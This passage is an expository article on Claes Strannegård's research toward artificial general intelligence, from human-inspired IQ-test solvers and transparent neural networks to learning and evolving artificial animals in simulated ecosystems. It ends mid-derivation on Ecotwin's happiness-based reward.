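# Claes Strannegård on artificial animals as a route to artificial general intelligence

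## From mathematical logic to programs that solve IQ tests

Claes Strannegård is a Swedish logician and AI researcher. He has looked for routes to artificial general intelligence since the mid-2000s, first through programs that imitate human reasoning and later by simulating animals that learn to satisfy their bodily needs. He began in pure logic and published a 1999 article in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* on Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. From 2006 he published on how people actually reason in logic. He was promoted to professor of cognitive science at the University of Gothenburg in 2023. In a later interview with the university, *New professor is creating AI that imitates animal cognition*, he said he had also started and managed several IT companies. His staff page, *Claes Strannegård*, still listed him as professor in July 2024.

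Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and solve problems across very different areas, as humans do. When Strannegård took up the subject, AI programs were specialized. A program that played chess could not steer a robot in a car factory, or vice versa. The human brain was the only known system with general intelligence, so he and his colleagues turned to psychology for ideas.

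They also drew on reinforcement learning, in which a program uses reward and punishment to learn which actions to take. The program tries an action, receives a number, and adjusts itself to take actions with high numbers more often. Someone has to decide what to reward, but doesn't have to supply the right action in advance. The early programs use rewards only to score examples, while the artificial animals depend on them entirely.

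Strannegård called his first approach anthropomorphic AI. Strannegård, Nizamani and Persson explained the reasoning in *A General System for Learning and Reasoning in Symbolic Domains* (2014). Programs that search for solutions run into a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of candidates grows so fast with their length that no computer can check them all. Yet people solve many of the same problems with a very small working memory. If a program contains a good model of such a person, with similar limits on memory and calculation, then a solution must lie within what the model can do, and the program can limit its search to that space. The model has to perform at least as well as a person but doesn't have to be psychologically accurate, which makes it easier to build.

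### A limit taken from human memory

Number sequences were the main test case. A common mathematical account treats the pattern in a sequence as the shortest program that outputs the sequence and then stops. The length of that program, in some fixed programming language, is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because one line of code prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce them.

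No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. To show that a program is the shortest that prints a sequence, one has to rule out every shorter program. A shorter program that is still running might yet print the sequence, and no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will ever stop, a result known as the halting problem. One existing remedy, due to Leonid Levin, counts running time as well as length. In 2013 Strannegård, Nizamani and colleagues proposed another in *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models*, which was to count only the calculations that fit inside a model of a human problem solver.

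Their program, SeqSolver, describes sequences in a tiny language. A rule may contain whole numbers, the position *n*, earlier members of the sequence (*f*(*n*−1) for the previous one, *f*(*n*−2) for the one before that) and the four operations of arithmetic. Its length is the number of digits, symbols and operations in it, not counting trailing zeros. SeqSolver evaluates a rule by rewriting it line by line, using ten-by-ten arithmetic tables and a few algebraic laws, and no line may be longer than eight. For example, it can compute 27 × 3 by rewriting it as (30 − 3) × 3, then 30 × 3 − 3 × 3, and after a few more lines 81, with no line longer than seven. The limit rules out 67 × 89, because splitting it into 67 × 80 + 67 × 9 already produces a line of length nine.

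A limit of eight is high compared with human working memory. The psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items in 1956, and later research suggests about four in young adults. When Strannegård and colleagues lowered the limit to seven, SeqSolver's score fell. Raising it to nine did not change the score but made the program much slower.

The limit makes this version of Kolmogorov complexity computable because the program can abandon any rule whose computation exceeds it, so no rule can keep the search running forever. This guarantee is hardly necessary in SeqSolver, where plain arithmetic always finishes, but it would matter more in a language with stronger operations. In SeqSolver, the limit mainly discards rules that would be too laborious for a person.

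The sequence 4, 7, 12, 20 shows what the search has to deal with. Two quite different rules fit it:

| Rule | Third number | Fourth number | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*n*−1) + *f*(*n*−2) + 1 | 7 + 4 + 1 = 12 | 12 + 7 + 1 = 20 | 20 + 12 + 1 = 33 |
| (*f*(*n*−1) − *f*(*n*−2)) × 4 | (7 − 4) × 4 = 12 | (12 − 7) × 4 = 20 | (20 − 12) × 4 = 32 |

Both rules have length five, so shortness cannot decide between them. SeqSolver therefore has further preferences, in a fixed order. After shorter rules, it favours rules that cover the whole sequence over rules that cover only every second or third number (as in 5, 10, 1, 2, 22, 44, where each second number doubles the one before it). Next come rules that do not mention the position *n*, and last, rules that predict a smaller number. Here only the last preference separates the two, and it picks 32. Nothing in mathematics makes 32 more correct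 than 33. (Strictly, the paper's own definition excludes both rules in this case, because the starting values must make up less than half of the sequence and two out of four is exactly half.)

### What the scores cover

Strannegård, Amirghasemi and Ulfsbäcker (2013), in *An Anthropomorphic Method for Number Sequence Problems*, reported on a related program, Asolver. It scored above IQ 140 on the number sequences in PJP, a Swedish test for predicting job performance, while the mathematical packages Mathematica and Maple scored below 100. SeqSolver then faced three tests, with thirty seconds for each item:

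| Program | PJP (11 items) | PA (29 items) | IST (38 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqSolver | 11 | 29 | 28 |
| Mathematica | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Maple | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| WolframAlpha | 6 | 9 | 12 |

SeqSolver's full marks on PJP and PA are weak evidence of its ability, because the team used both tests while developing the program. The IST result is more informative because those items were new to the program. It corresponds to an IQ of at least 130; the test's comparison group was too small for an exact figure. WolframAlpha's 12 correct answers correspond to an IQ of 99, so an average test-taker presumably solves about 12 of the 38 items. The comparison with the other tools is a little unfair, because their makers did not design them to guess which continuation a test author had in mind. Still, it shows that building in what people find simple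 helped more on these items than including more mathematics.

The other kind of puzzle the group tried was progressive matrices, in which the solver sees a grid of figures with one missing and has to work out what belongs in the gap. *An Anthropomorphic Solver for Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Cirillo and Ström, 2010), a master's thesis that Strannegård supervised, preceded the journal article, *An Anthropomorphic Method for Progressive Matrix Problems* (Strannegård, Cirillo and Ström, 2013). The program in the article used strategies that high-scoring people had reported using. It solved 28 of the 36 problems in sets C, D and E of Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, which is roughly an IQ of 100, without using the multiple-choice answers. Leaving out the answers makes the task harder and closer to problems outside tests, which seldom come with a list of options.

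The press reported a higher score than the papers did. New Atlas, in *Genius Swedish computer program has IQ of 150*, wrote of a program that scores 150 on "standard non-verbal IQ test questions". According to the same article, though, the program scored at least 150 only on number sequences and was average on picture problems. The papers report "above 140" on PJP and "at least 130" on IST. A person's score on a few number sequences is informative because it tends to correlate with other abilities. A program that can only solve such puzzles has no other abilities for the score to indicate, so its "IQ" is best read as a count of solved items. Puzzles of this level are no longer hard for the leading general-purpose AI models, which were not built for IQ tests.

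It is less clear how far the method applies beyond tests. Strannegård and colleagues argued that it extends to objects other than numbers and operations other than arithmetic, and so is useful for AGI. However, Strannegård said in New Atlas that it could suit data with a psychological component, such as financial data, but was not as good for data such as weather records, where the human mind plays no part. This seems right, and it limits the method considerably. People write IQ-test items for other people to solve, so a filter modelled on human limits removes mostly wrong answers, but with natural data it might remove many right ones too.

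### Learning the rules from examples

SeqSolver was also limited because its developers had written the arithmetic into it. O*, which Strannegård and colleagues presented in 2014, starts with no rules and builds them from examples. In *Artificial intelligence that imitates children's learning*, the University of Gothenburg explained the idea with the example of a child learning multiplication. A child who knows that 2 × 0 = 0 and 3 × 0 = 0 can spot a pattern and conclude that 17 × 0 = 0. But from 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1, the child may also conclude that 2 × 2 = 2, and has to drop the pattern on finding that it gives wrong answers.

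O* receives examples in small batches. Each example pairs an expression with a result and carries a number, which is positive if the program should be able to derive the result and negative if it should not. These numbers act like the rewards and punishments in reinforcement learning. After each batch, O* looks for at most three new rules that raise its total score as far as possible. If several sets of rules score equally well, it chooses the smallest, a formal version of Occam's razor. It breaks any remaining tie by choosing the set with the most variables, which favours general rules over particular facts. If it finds no general rule, it memorises the example. O* works within human-like limits, which in the demonstrations are at most eight parts per expression and ten steps per derivation.

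O* relies heavily on incorrect examples to rule out false generalizations. Given 1 + 0 = 1 as a correct example and 1 + 1 = 1 as an incorrect one, it learns that *x* + 0 = *x*. Without the incorrect example, it would have learned the simple and general but false rule that *x* + *y* = *x*. After enough such lessons, O* could calculate 67 × 8 = 536, a problem it had not seen. It could also continue the sequence 8, 11, 14 by forming the rules that the sequence starts at 8 and that each number is the previous one plus 3.

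A sister program, OCCAM, did something similar with a fragment of English. In *Symbolic Reasoning with Bounded Cognitive Resources*, Strannegård, Nizamani and colleagues gave it "Alice crawls" as a correct sentence and "Alice" alone as an incorrect one. OCCAM memorised the correct sentence. When "Alice plays" came next, it added a rule that "crawls" can take the place of "plays" instead of memorising the new sentence. From "Bob crawls" it derived a matching rule for the two names, and it could then accept "Bob plays" with no further learning. *Learning Propositional Logic From Scratch*, by Nizamani and Strannegård, describes agents that learn logic in the same way. Strannegård and colleagues report that O* later beat the average person at telling tautologies (formulas that are true in every case) from other formulas.

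The logic result is a measured comparison with people, while the arithmetic and grammar results are demonstrations that use a few examples, which the researchers chose and put in a helpful order. The grammar's vocabulary is four English words plus "OK". Strannegård and colleagues left open how general the approach is, how well it scales and how sensitive it is to the choice of examples.

The 2014 program also differs from the child in the illustration, who can drop a bad pattern. O* only adds rules, so a counterexample helps if it arrives in the same batch, but not after O* has added the false rule. Strannegård, Nizamani and colleagues (2017) described a later version that fixed this, an agent called Alice that keeps forming, testing and revising its hypotheses.

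In 2013 and 2014, the team from Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology won the Kurzweil Prize, an award for exceptional contributions to AGI research.

### Transparent neural networks

O* and OCCAM work on symbols, and somebody has to supply the symbols. A system that learns from the world must also deal with tastes, sounds and brightness, which come in degrees. Artificial neural networks handle such input well, but what a network has learned lies in large tables of connection strengths, and people can rarely work out from those what even a small network computes. Strannegård, Häggström and colleagues (2012), in *Transparent Neural Networks*, proposed a network that people could read, together with an algorithm that grows it through contact with its surroundings. A year later Strannegård, von Haugwitz and colleagues, in *A Cognitive Architecture Based on Dual Process Theory*, defined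 a version with five types of node:

- A *sensor* node carries one input from outside, as a strength between 0 and 1.
- A *motor* node passes a signal on to an output, such as speech or movement.
- A *minimum* node outputs the smaller of its two inputs. It is strongly active only when both inputs are, so it means "this and that together".
- A *delay* node outputs its input one time step later.
- A *space* node stores a value μ and outputs exp(−(*x* − μ)²/σ²) for an input *x*, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 with distance. With the standard width σ = 0.25, a node that stores 0.5 outputs 1 for an input of 0.5 and about 0.37 for an input of 0.75.

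These few parts make the network readable. One can trace any node's inputs back to the sensors and describe what makes it active. For instance, a chain of minimum and delay nodes can represent the arithmetical fact 3 + 4 → 7, and its top node becomes active only when those symbols appear in that order. An engineer can also predict the effect of removing a node, which is seldom possible with an ordinary network. However, the published diagrams contain only a handful of nodes each, and a network of many thousands might be hard to follow even if its parts are simple.

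A separate set of connections carries associations, such as the one from lightning to thunder. Strannegård and colleagues kept these apart from the connections that carry perception so that the network could distinguish an imagined lion from a real one. When two nodes are active together, the network adds a node that stands for the pair. Each node has a score that decays along the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured in people, and the network deletes the node when its score falls too low. The network therefore retains events that recur rather than coincidences.

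The evidence for the design consists of small worked examples. Strannegård and colleagues traced how the network would calculate 17 × 3, prove a simple tautology, extend the sequence 1, 2 to 1, 2, 3, 5, and move by association from coffee to sugar to Brazil to football. They had programmed only part of the design, and a master's thesis at Chalmers, *Transparent Neural Networks, an Implementation*, added a toolbox for building and evaluating such networks. They expected the network to perform above the average human level because their earlier models of logic and number sequences had done so, but they gave no test scores for this network.

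In the seminar abstract *Transparent neural networks*, Strannegård wrote that the ultimate goal was a model that develops intelligence autonomously, solely by interacting with its environment. The growth rules published in 2013 build up memories without reward, so they provide no basis for choosing one action over another. In his artificial animals, bodily needs would provide that basis.

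## One design for every artificial animal

In the 1980s S. W. Wilson proposed studying intelligence through simulated animals that have to survive. In *Knowledge Growth in an Artificial Animal* (1986), Wilson called such an animal an animat. An animat senses, acts and has needs, and it can be a simulation or a robot. It receives many signals, of which only a few matter at any moment, and its actions change what it senses. Some signals, such as those that come with food or pain, have a special status, and the animat acts to get the best mix of them it can. Wilson thought animals show the essence of intelligence by surviving in real environments, so researchers could learn something about intelligence from even a simple simulated animal, as long as its problems resembled those of a real one.

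In 1991 Wilson turned this into a research programme, the "animat path to AI". Hahm (2025) explains in *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals* that researchers were to place animats in progressively harder environments. To do so, they needed a way to rank environments by difficulty and a measure of how efficiently an animat copes with them.

By 2017 Strannegård had taken up this path, building partly on his earlier work but turning to a different kind of problem. *Learning and Decision-making in Artificial Animals* (Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues, 2018) sharply contrasts the animat path with AGI strategies that focus on particular problem domains, with IQ tests as the first example of such a domain.

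### From animals to general intelligence

The argument for the animat path is that humans are animals, so human intelligence is a special case of animal intelligence. Strannegård, Xu and colleagues put this most strongly in *Combining Evolution and Learning in Computational Ecosystems* (2020), where they argue that general intelligence, as people usually define it, is a special case of human intelligence, and so the animat path "automatically leads to" AGI.

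This only follows if the model covers all of animal intelligence. A complete model would include humans, so building it would mean solving the original problem. A model of sheep and frogs may leave out whatever is particular to humans, just as a program that plays noughts and crosses can't play chess, though both are board games.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, raised a similar objection to the approach of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots and hoped to reach higher intelligence by adding more skills. Kirsh granted that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts, but doubted that wandering and avoiding obstacles would lead to thought. Someone who has the concept "red" understands that apples and paint can both be red, and can consider a red thing that isn't there. Strannegård's animats can learn that red berries are bad to eat, but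 they use this knowledge only when they perceive one. Strannegård and colleagues accepted part of this point, since they suggested adding a working memory and a rule-rewriting engine, as in his earlier programs, to make symbolic reasoning possible.

They propose to close the gap between simple animals and humans in steps, by refining one generic animat until it survives in larger and more complex classes of environments. The goal stays the same throughout because all animals face the problem of survival. Hahm points out that evolution provides a precedent, since it produced human intelligence by building on that of simpler animals. This makes the path a reasonable research programme, but taking it means dropping the word "automatically", because each step could fail and has to be tested.

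The strategy also assumes that one set of learning rules works for all animals. Balkenius (1994), in *Biological Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, used animal experiments to argue that no such general rules exist. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave some rats water that came with a flash and a noise, and gave others sweet-tasting water. They then either shocked the rats or made them ill. The rats readily linked the flash and noise with shock, and the taste with illness, but hardly learned the opposite pairings. In Strannegård's model, all such links start at zero and follow the same rule, so a flash is as easy to link with illness as a taste is.

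An engineer can give an animat built-in reflexes, which would reproduce some inborn differences between species, but not the difference in what they learn easily. Strannegård and colleagues also said they did not claim biological realism. That is a fair defence of the program, but it weakens the argument for the program, which relies on real animals sharing the same basic mechanisms.

### Needs, rewards and decisions

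*Generic animats* (2017), by Claes Strannegård, Nils Svangård, Joscha Bach and Bas Steunebrink, presented the first version of the design. David Lindström joined them for the fuller 2018 paper. The prototype ran in Minecraft, a computer game whose world is made of blocks. An engineer defines an animat by choosing its needs, sensors and motors. The rules for learning and decision-making are the same for a frog animat as for a bee animat.

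A need is a bodily quantity, such as energy or water, with a level between 0 and 1. The animat has all it can use at 1 and dies at 0. Its vitality is the lowest of its need levels, so an animat with water at 0.8 and energy at 0.6 has a vitality of 0.6. Strannegård and colleagues used the minimum instead of an average because no amount of water makes up for a lack of energy. The animat makes all its decisions to maintain homeostasis, which means keeping every need within a survivable range.

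Rewards come from changes in the needs. If eating raises energy from 0.6 to 0.7, the reward for energy is 0.1, and a fall counts as punishment. Each need has its own reward, and the animat never adds them into one number.

The memory is a simplified version of the transparent neural networks. Its sensors are either on or off. An AND node is active when all its inputs are active together, and a SEQ node when its inputs were active in a given order. The animat bases its decisions only on the most detailed active patterns. If the nodes "berry" and "berry AND red" are both active, it uses only the second.

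For every combination of a need, a pattern and an action, the memory holds a local Q-value, which estimates how good that action is for that need when the animat perceives that pattern. After each action, the animat updates the value as follows, in the form that Strannegård and colleagues gave in 2020:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* + γ*M* − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward just received for the need, and *M* is the highest estimate for the same need among the actions available in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The bracketed part is the prediction error, the difference between what the animat got (including what it can now expect) and what it had predicted.

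The 2018 paper has γ(*M* − *Q*) in place of γ*M* − *Q*. This is probably a slip, because the 2017 paper, *Generic animats*, had the usual form. With γ at 0 and a constant reward, *Q* settles at that reward under the usual rule, while the 2018 version would keep adding rewards to *Q* without end.

The animat's policy, its rule for selecting actions, combines these estimates with the present state of the body. For each action and each need, the animat adds the need's present level to the estimate for that action. It can first multiply the estimate by a constant to give the future more or less weight. It then finds the lowest sum for each action and chooses the action whose lowest sum is highest. If several patterns count at once, it averages their estimates, and the 2018 version gives less weight to estimates that have fluctuated a lot. With a small probability, the animat instead tries an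 action at random.

The first sheep in the 2018 experiments shows how this works. On grass, eating changes its energy by +0.1 and its water by −0.001. Drinking there lowers both by 0.05, and moving lowers both by 0.001. Suppose that the learned values equal these immediate changes and that the constant is 1. The sums for energy and water are then:

| Action on grass | Energy 0.6, water 0.8 | Lowest | Energy 0.8, water 0.3 | Lowest |
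|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.7 and 0.799 | 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.299 | 0.299 |
| Move | 0.599 and 0.799 | 0.599 | 0.799 and 0.299 | 0.299 |
| Drink | 0.55 and 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 |

The hungry sheep eats. For the thirsty sheep, eating and moving have the same immediate value, because neither brings water at once. The sheep needs an estimate of future reward to choose to go to the water.

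Suppose γ is 0.9, the water is two steps from the grass, and each drink there is worth 0.1. Ignoring the upper limit of 1 on the need, a long series of drinks is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. One step away, the series is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.001 = 0.899, and on the grass it is worth 0.9 × 0.899 − 0.001 ≈ 0.808. Eating first delays everything by a step and reduces the value to about 0.726. The sums for water are now 1.108 for moving and 1.026 for eating, so the sheep sets off.

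These estimates are somewhat optimistic. The value for water is calculated as if the sheep will do only what is best for water from then on, and the value for energy as if it will do only what is best for energy, but the sheep can't do both.

### Learning from surprise

Adjusting Q-values is not enough if the memory has no node for a relevant pattern, so the animat also uses structural learning, which adds or removes nodes. This learning starts when the animat is surprised, meaning that a fairly reliable Q-value has changed by more than a set amount in one step. The animat then looks for two patterns that were both active and whose combination would have predicted the outcome well, and joins them with an AND node. If it finds no good pair, it looks for a pattern from the previous moment that could form a SEQ node with a current one. It can also delete an AND node whose Q-values are about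 the same as those of one of its parts, since such a node doesn't affect decisions.

Strannegård and colleagues illustrated this with a story about a bear. The bear eats blueberries, finds them nourishing, and learns that eating berries leads to reward. Later it eats red honeysuckle berries, which make it vomit, and it adds the node "berry AND red" with a negative value. For months it avoids all red berries. Then, very hungry before winter, it risks eating some shiny red cranberries and finds them delicious. It adds the node "berry AND red AND shiny", and after that no berry in its forest surprises it.

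The bear learns only the distinctions its needs require, so it doesn't learn to tell apart two kinds of berry that are equally good to eat. However, the model doesn't explain why the bear tried the cranberries. Hunger lowers the sums for all actions by the same amount, so it gives the bear no reason to choose one that it expects to be harmful. Under the 2018 rules, the bear would have eaten the cranberries only through a random experiment, whether hungry or full. The 2020 paper's refined policy is meant to encourage exploration when needs have been falling.

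### The eight experiments

The 2018 experiments put the animats into very small worlds. Time passes in steps, or ticks, and the main measure is how vitality develops.

The first sheep world has three blocks: grass, sand and water. The sheep identifies them with sensors for green, red and blue. Its memory settled after 20 ticks, and from then on the sheep alternated between eating and drinking according to the more pressing need. The control, an identical sheep that acted at random, soon died. The comparison shows that the sheep learned something useful, but not that it needed a growing memory.

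The second world replaces the sand with a swamp that activates the green and blue sensors together. Eating or drinking there makes the sheep vomit and lose energy and water. At tick 25 the sheep added a node for green and blue together, and it survived. The control could adjust its Q-values but not add nodes, so it had to use the same value for drinking at "blue" in good water and in swamp, and it died.

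In the third world, the sheep walks along a path where it first finds good water and grass, and later poisoned water that looks the same as the good water. Every poisoned block has sand to its left. At tick 75 the sheep added the node "red SEQ blue", meaning blue just after red, and so learned to avoid water that follows sand. The control could not add SEQ nodes and died at tick 100.

The other five experiments were about finding food and moving around:

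| Animal | Task | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copepod, a small crustacean | Find and eat algae | Random actions | Learned in about 20 ticks; the control died |
| Frog | Jump by extending both hind legs at once | None | Preferred jumping from tick 3 |
| Toad | Crawl by extending its hind legs in turn | No sense of its own leg positions | Learned to crawl |
| Fish | Find the good end of a row of seven blocks | None | Succeeded from either end |
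| Bee | Collect nectar from 12 flowers and avoid 3 others | None | Collected the last nectar at tick 161 |

The bee has one sensor for scent on the left and one for scent on the right, and both are active when the scent is roughly straight ahead. At tick 7 it added a node that combines the two, and it learned to fly forward when that node was active.

The experiments support the claim that one set of rules can handle several kinds of body. *Generic animats* made the broader claim that the animats could adapt to arbitrary block worlds, but a few hand-built examples are weak evidence for that. The prototype was also simpler than the published model and could run only one animat at a time.

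### Growing memories and fixed ones

In the abstract of the 2018 paper, Strannegård and colleagues wrote that the results indicate that growing memories are "strictly more powerful" than fixed ones, but in the conclusion they wrote only "more powerful". Two of the eight experiments, the second and third sheep worlds, test this directly, because they are the only ones in which the control differed in its ability to add nodes. The paper plots a single run for each animat. Animats explore at random, so another run could have gone differently.

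The larger problem is that the control's fixed memory had no nodes for combinations. Three on-off sensors allow only eight combinations. A fixed table with a row for each would have been enough to distinguish the swamp from the water, and a table of 64 rows that included the previous colour would have been enough to identify the poison. So these sheep needed to represent combinations, but not necessarily to grow new nodes for them. Growth should help when there are too many combinations to list and nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

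Mäkeläinen, Torén and Strannegård tested such a case in *Efficient Concept Formation in Large State Spaces* (2018). A cat looks for fish on a grid of nine squares. Eating a fish raises its energy by 0.3 when a green light is on and lowers it by 0.3 when a red light is on. Another 32 lights flash at random and are irrelevant, so the cat can face more than four billion situations. The team trained each of five programs 20 times, then tested it with learning switched off.

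Plain Q-learning, which keeps a separate table row for every situation it meets, did badly. An adaptation of the 2017 animat did better, but not as well as a deep Q-network, a neural network of fixed shape that estimates Q-values. The deep Q-network had just 200 adjustable weights, while the animat had grown to about 2,000 nodes.

Mäkeläinen and colleagues then gave the animat better rules for adding nodes. One rule joins nodes that have led sometimes to reward and sometimes to punishment, since such a node probably lumps together situations the cat should distinguish. The improved animat needed only about 700 nodes. The deep Q-network learned faster at first, but the improved animat soon overtook it and finished slightly ahead. This comparison is much better evidence than the sheep worlds provide, and it doesn't support the claim "strictly more powerful". The growing memory lost to the fixed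 network under one set of rules and narrowly beat it under another, so the quality of the rules mattered more than growth itself.

A year later, Strannegård, Carlström and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a different task in *Lifelong Learning Starting From Zero*. Their network, LL0, has no needs and takes no actions. It starts with no nodes and learns to classify examples by being given the correct answers. When it first receives the values for a blueberry (sweetness 0.6, sourness 0.4 and bitterness 0.2), it adds nodes that store them and a node that joins those nodes and points to "blueberry". After a wrong answer, it adds nodes in this way or splits off a shared part of an existing memory as a more general node. After a right answer, it fine-tunes its numbers by backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks. It also removes nodes that are seldom active.

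The team compared LL0 with four small fixed networks on four sets of data:

- On 2,000 points that form two intertwined spirals, LL0 reached 100% accuracy in less than one pass through the data. The best fixed network reached 80% after about 350 passes.
- On 1,797 images of handwritten digits, all the networks ended at about the same accuracy.
- On 569 descriptions of radiology images, LL0 learned about ten times faster and used about a tenth of the energy, which the team estimated from the number of calculations.
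- On 178 wines, it learned much faster but peaked slightly below the best fixed network.

The fast learning is impressive, although the spirals comparison favors LL0, which grew to about 160 nodes while the largest fixed network had 30 nodes in its hidden layers. LL0 also learned each data set separately, so the tests did not show whether it could learn new tasks without losing old ones, which is the main difficulty of lifelong learning. Strannegård and colleagues described LL0 as a prototype that "scales poorly to large data sets".

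Scale was also the main open problem for the animats. At the end of the 2018 paper, Strannegård and colleagues wrote that the model needed testing in much more complex ecosystems, especially ones with more than one animat.

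## Simulated ecosystems in which animals evolve and learn

When several animats share a world, they can compete for food, eat each other and have offspring. The population can then evolve over generations while each animat learns during its life. Strannegård wanted both processes in his model because natural intelligence came about through both, inside ecosystems.

In 2020 Strannegård and colleagues used an imaginary barnacle to argue that neither evolution nor learning can replace the other. The barnacle sits on a rock and can eat or ignore the green and red food that drifts past. If the green food slowly becomes toxic and the red food slowly becomes edible, a barnacle that learns can switch foods, while one with fixed behaviour dies. If the red food is deadly instead, a barnacle that learns by trial and error will eventually eat it and die, but a population might evolve a reflex against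 it.

The second case is more convincing than the first. A barnacle with fixed behaviour can't adapt to a change in its food, but a population of them might evolve to do so if the change takes many generations. Learning is necessary only when the environment changes faster than the population can evolve.

### An animat with a genome

Each animat in the 2020 model has a genotype, which describes its nervous system at birth, and a phenotype, which describes its current nervous system. Both are strings of bits that encode its patterns, actions, reflexes, needs, learned estimates and learning parameters. They start out identical, but the phenotype changes as the animat learns. The genotype stays fixed and provides the material for its offspring, so a sheep that has learned where to drink doesn't pass this knowledge on to its lambs.

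However, evolution can change the estimates an animat is born with. This partly answers the objection from the rat experiments, because a link between a taste and illness no longer has to start at zero.

Two animats can have offspring if they touch, are of opposite sex and fertile age, and have sufficiently similar genomes. Apart from mutations, a child inherits every reflex that both parents have and has an even chance of inheriting each reflex that only one parent has. The parents give part of their energy and water to their young. An animat can now die of old age as well as of an unmet need. The animats that survive and mate leave the most offspring, without the engineer-written formula that many evolutionary programs use to score candidates and select the ones that breed.

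Strannegård and colleagues also wanted exploration to depend on how well the animat is doing. A lamprey that is feeding on a host fish should not let go just to explore, but if the host dies, it should. They therefore measured how much each need had changed over a set number of ticks, and gave every action an exploration value for each need:

exploration value = random number between 0 and 1 − recent change in the need

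The animat multiplies this by a constant and adds it to its usual estimate for the need. As before, it chooses the action whose lowest sum is highest. The formula was meant to make an animat explore more when its needs are falling, but the published version doesn't. The recent change in a need is the same for all actions, so if energy is the only need and has fallen by 0.3, every action gets the same bonus and their order doesn't change. With two needs the formula can even do harm, because raising the sums for the falling need makes that need less likely to decide the choice. Multiplying the random number by one minus the recent change would work better, since the random part would then grow as the need fell.

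### The example ecosystems and the claim of general intelligence

Three of the paper's five example ecosystems contain a single frog on a path, and nothing breeds in them. They closely resemble the three sheep worlds of 2018, including the swamp and the poisoned water, and the frog learns much the same lessons.

The fourth simulation starts with two male and two female sheep among grass, water and sand. By tick 97 the sheep had reproduced. By tick 123 several generations had been born, and some sheep had died of old age or lack of resources. The fifth starts with six sheep, four wolves and ten patches of grass. Strannegård and colleagues followed one sheep and one wolf. The sheep, born at tick 200, learned to eat and later to drink, but still had trouble finding resources after about tick 282. The wolf, born at tick 220, quickly learned to drink and began to eat at tick 280.

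These runs show that the animats can live, breed and learn in a shared world, at least for a while, but not that evolution improved them. Showing that would require comparing later generations with earlier ones, or with a population that could not mutate.

Strannegård and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the model has general intelligence "in a primitive form", since it can learn simple locomotion, navigation, foraging, language and arithmetic. The evidence comes from separate studies, and language and arithmetic required extra components. In the language study, an animat used additional variables for associations to learn to link the sounds of the word "cold" with its sensor for cold. The arithmetic study used a rule-learning program similar to O*, with a working memory and abstraction variables that the generic animat lacks.

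The paper sets a stricter standard, that a single design should learn to survive in many ecosystems and also master areas such as language, logic and mathematics. No single animat did this. The studies show that researchers can extend a common framework to several areas, which is useful but is not yet general intelligence, even in a primitive form. The paper also shows that an animat with the right reflexes can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But someone has to write those reflexes, so the result doesn't show that an animat can learn them.

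### Ecotwin and its three networks

Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues (2021), in *The Ecosystem Path to AGI*, proposed modelling the process that led to the brain instead of the brain itself. In nature, an animal faces predators, prey, competitors, possible mates and difficult terrain, and intelligence can help with all of them. A good enough ecosystem simulator should therefore select for intelligence. Their simulator, Ecotwin, is open source and runs in Unity, a program for building 3D computer games.

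An animal in Ecotwin has three separate networks. The reflex network receives the animal's sensory input and gives each action a value of −1 (block), 0 (permit) or 1 (force). The policy network receives the same input and selects one action, which gets a 1 while all the others get a 0. Ecotwin adds the two values for each action, and the animal performs every action whose sum is above zero:

| Reflex network | Policy network selects the action | Policy network selects another action |
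|---|---|---|
| Blocks (−1) | 0: not performed | −1: not performed |
| Permits (0) | 1: performed | 0: not performed |
| Forces (1) | 2: performed | 1: performed |

A newborn lamb, for example, can have one reflex that forces it to suck and another that stops it from inhaling liquid. If the policy network selects inhaling at the wrong moment, the second reflex brings the sum to 0 and the lamb doesn't inhale. An animal can also perform several actions at once, or none.

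The option to block actions is an important improvement, because in the 2020 model a reflex could only add an action. The barnacle evolved a reflex to do nothing when it perceived red food, but under the published rules it could still have decided to eat.

The third network, the happiness network, turns sensory input such as energy, oxygen and smells into a single number. The reward at each step is the change in this number since the previous step. Only the policy network learns during an animal's life, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The reflex and happiness networks are supposed to change only through evolution, although the researchers often wrote them by hand. Ecotwin lacks the local Q-values and the rules for growing a memory that were central to the earlier animats.

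### What a reward for rising happiness favours

When happiness is a single number, one well-met need can make up for another that is poorly met. The 2018 design avoided this by keeping a separate reward for each need and judging an action by the need that would be worst off. *AI Tool for Exploring How Economic Activities Impact Local Ecosystems* (Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of Ecotwin that calculates happiness as log(1 + glucose) + log(1 + hydration). The paper states that high glucose does not compensate for low hydration, but under this formula it does. A fox that has just died of thirst, with hydration at 0 and glucose at its maximum of 8, scores log 9 + log 1 = log 9. A fox with 2 of each scores log 3 + log 3, which is also log 9.

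Designers can limit such trade-offs by choosing a different formula. In *A Generic Model of Motivation in Artificial Animals Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Kleve and Ferrari (2022) gave vital needs priority over the others.

Rewarding changes in happiness also has a less obvious consequence. Let *H*₀ be the animal's happiness now, *H*₁ its happiness one step later, and so on, and let γ be the discount rate. The total discounted reward is:

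(*H*₁ − *H*₀) + γ(*H*₂ − *H*₁) + γ²(*H*₃ − *H*₂) + …

Every level after *H*₀ occurs twice, once with a plus sign and once, discounted one step further, with a minus sign. Collecting the terms gives:

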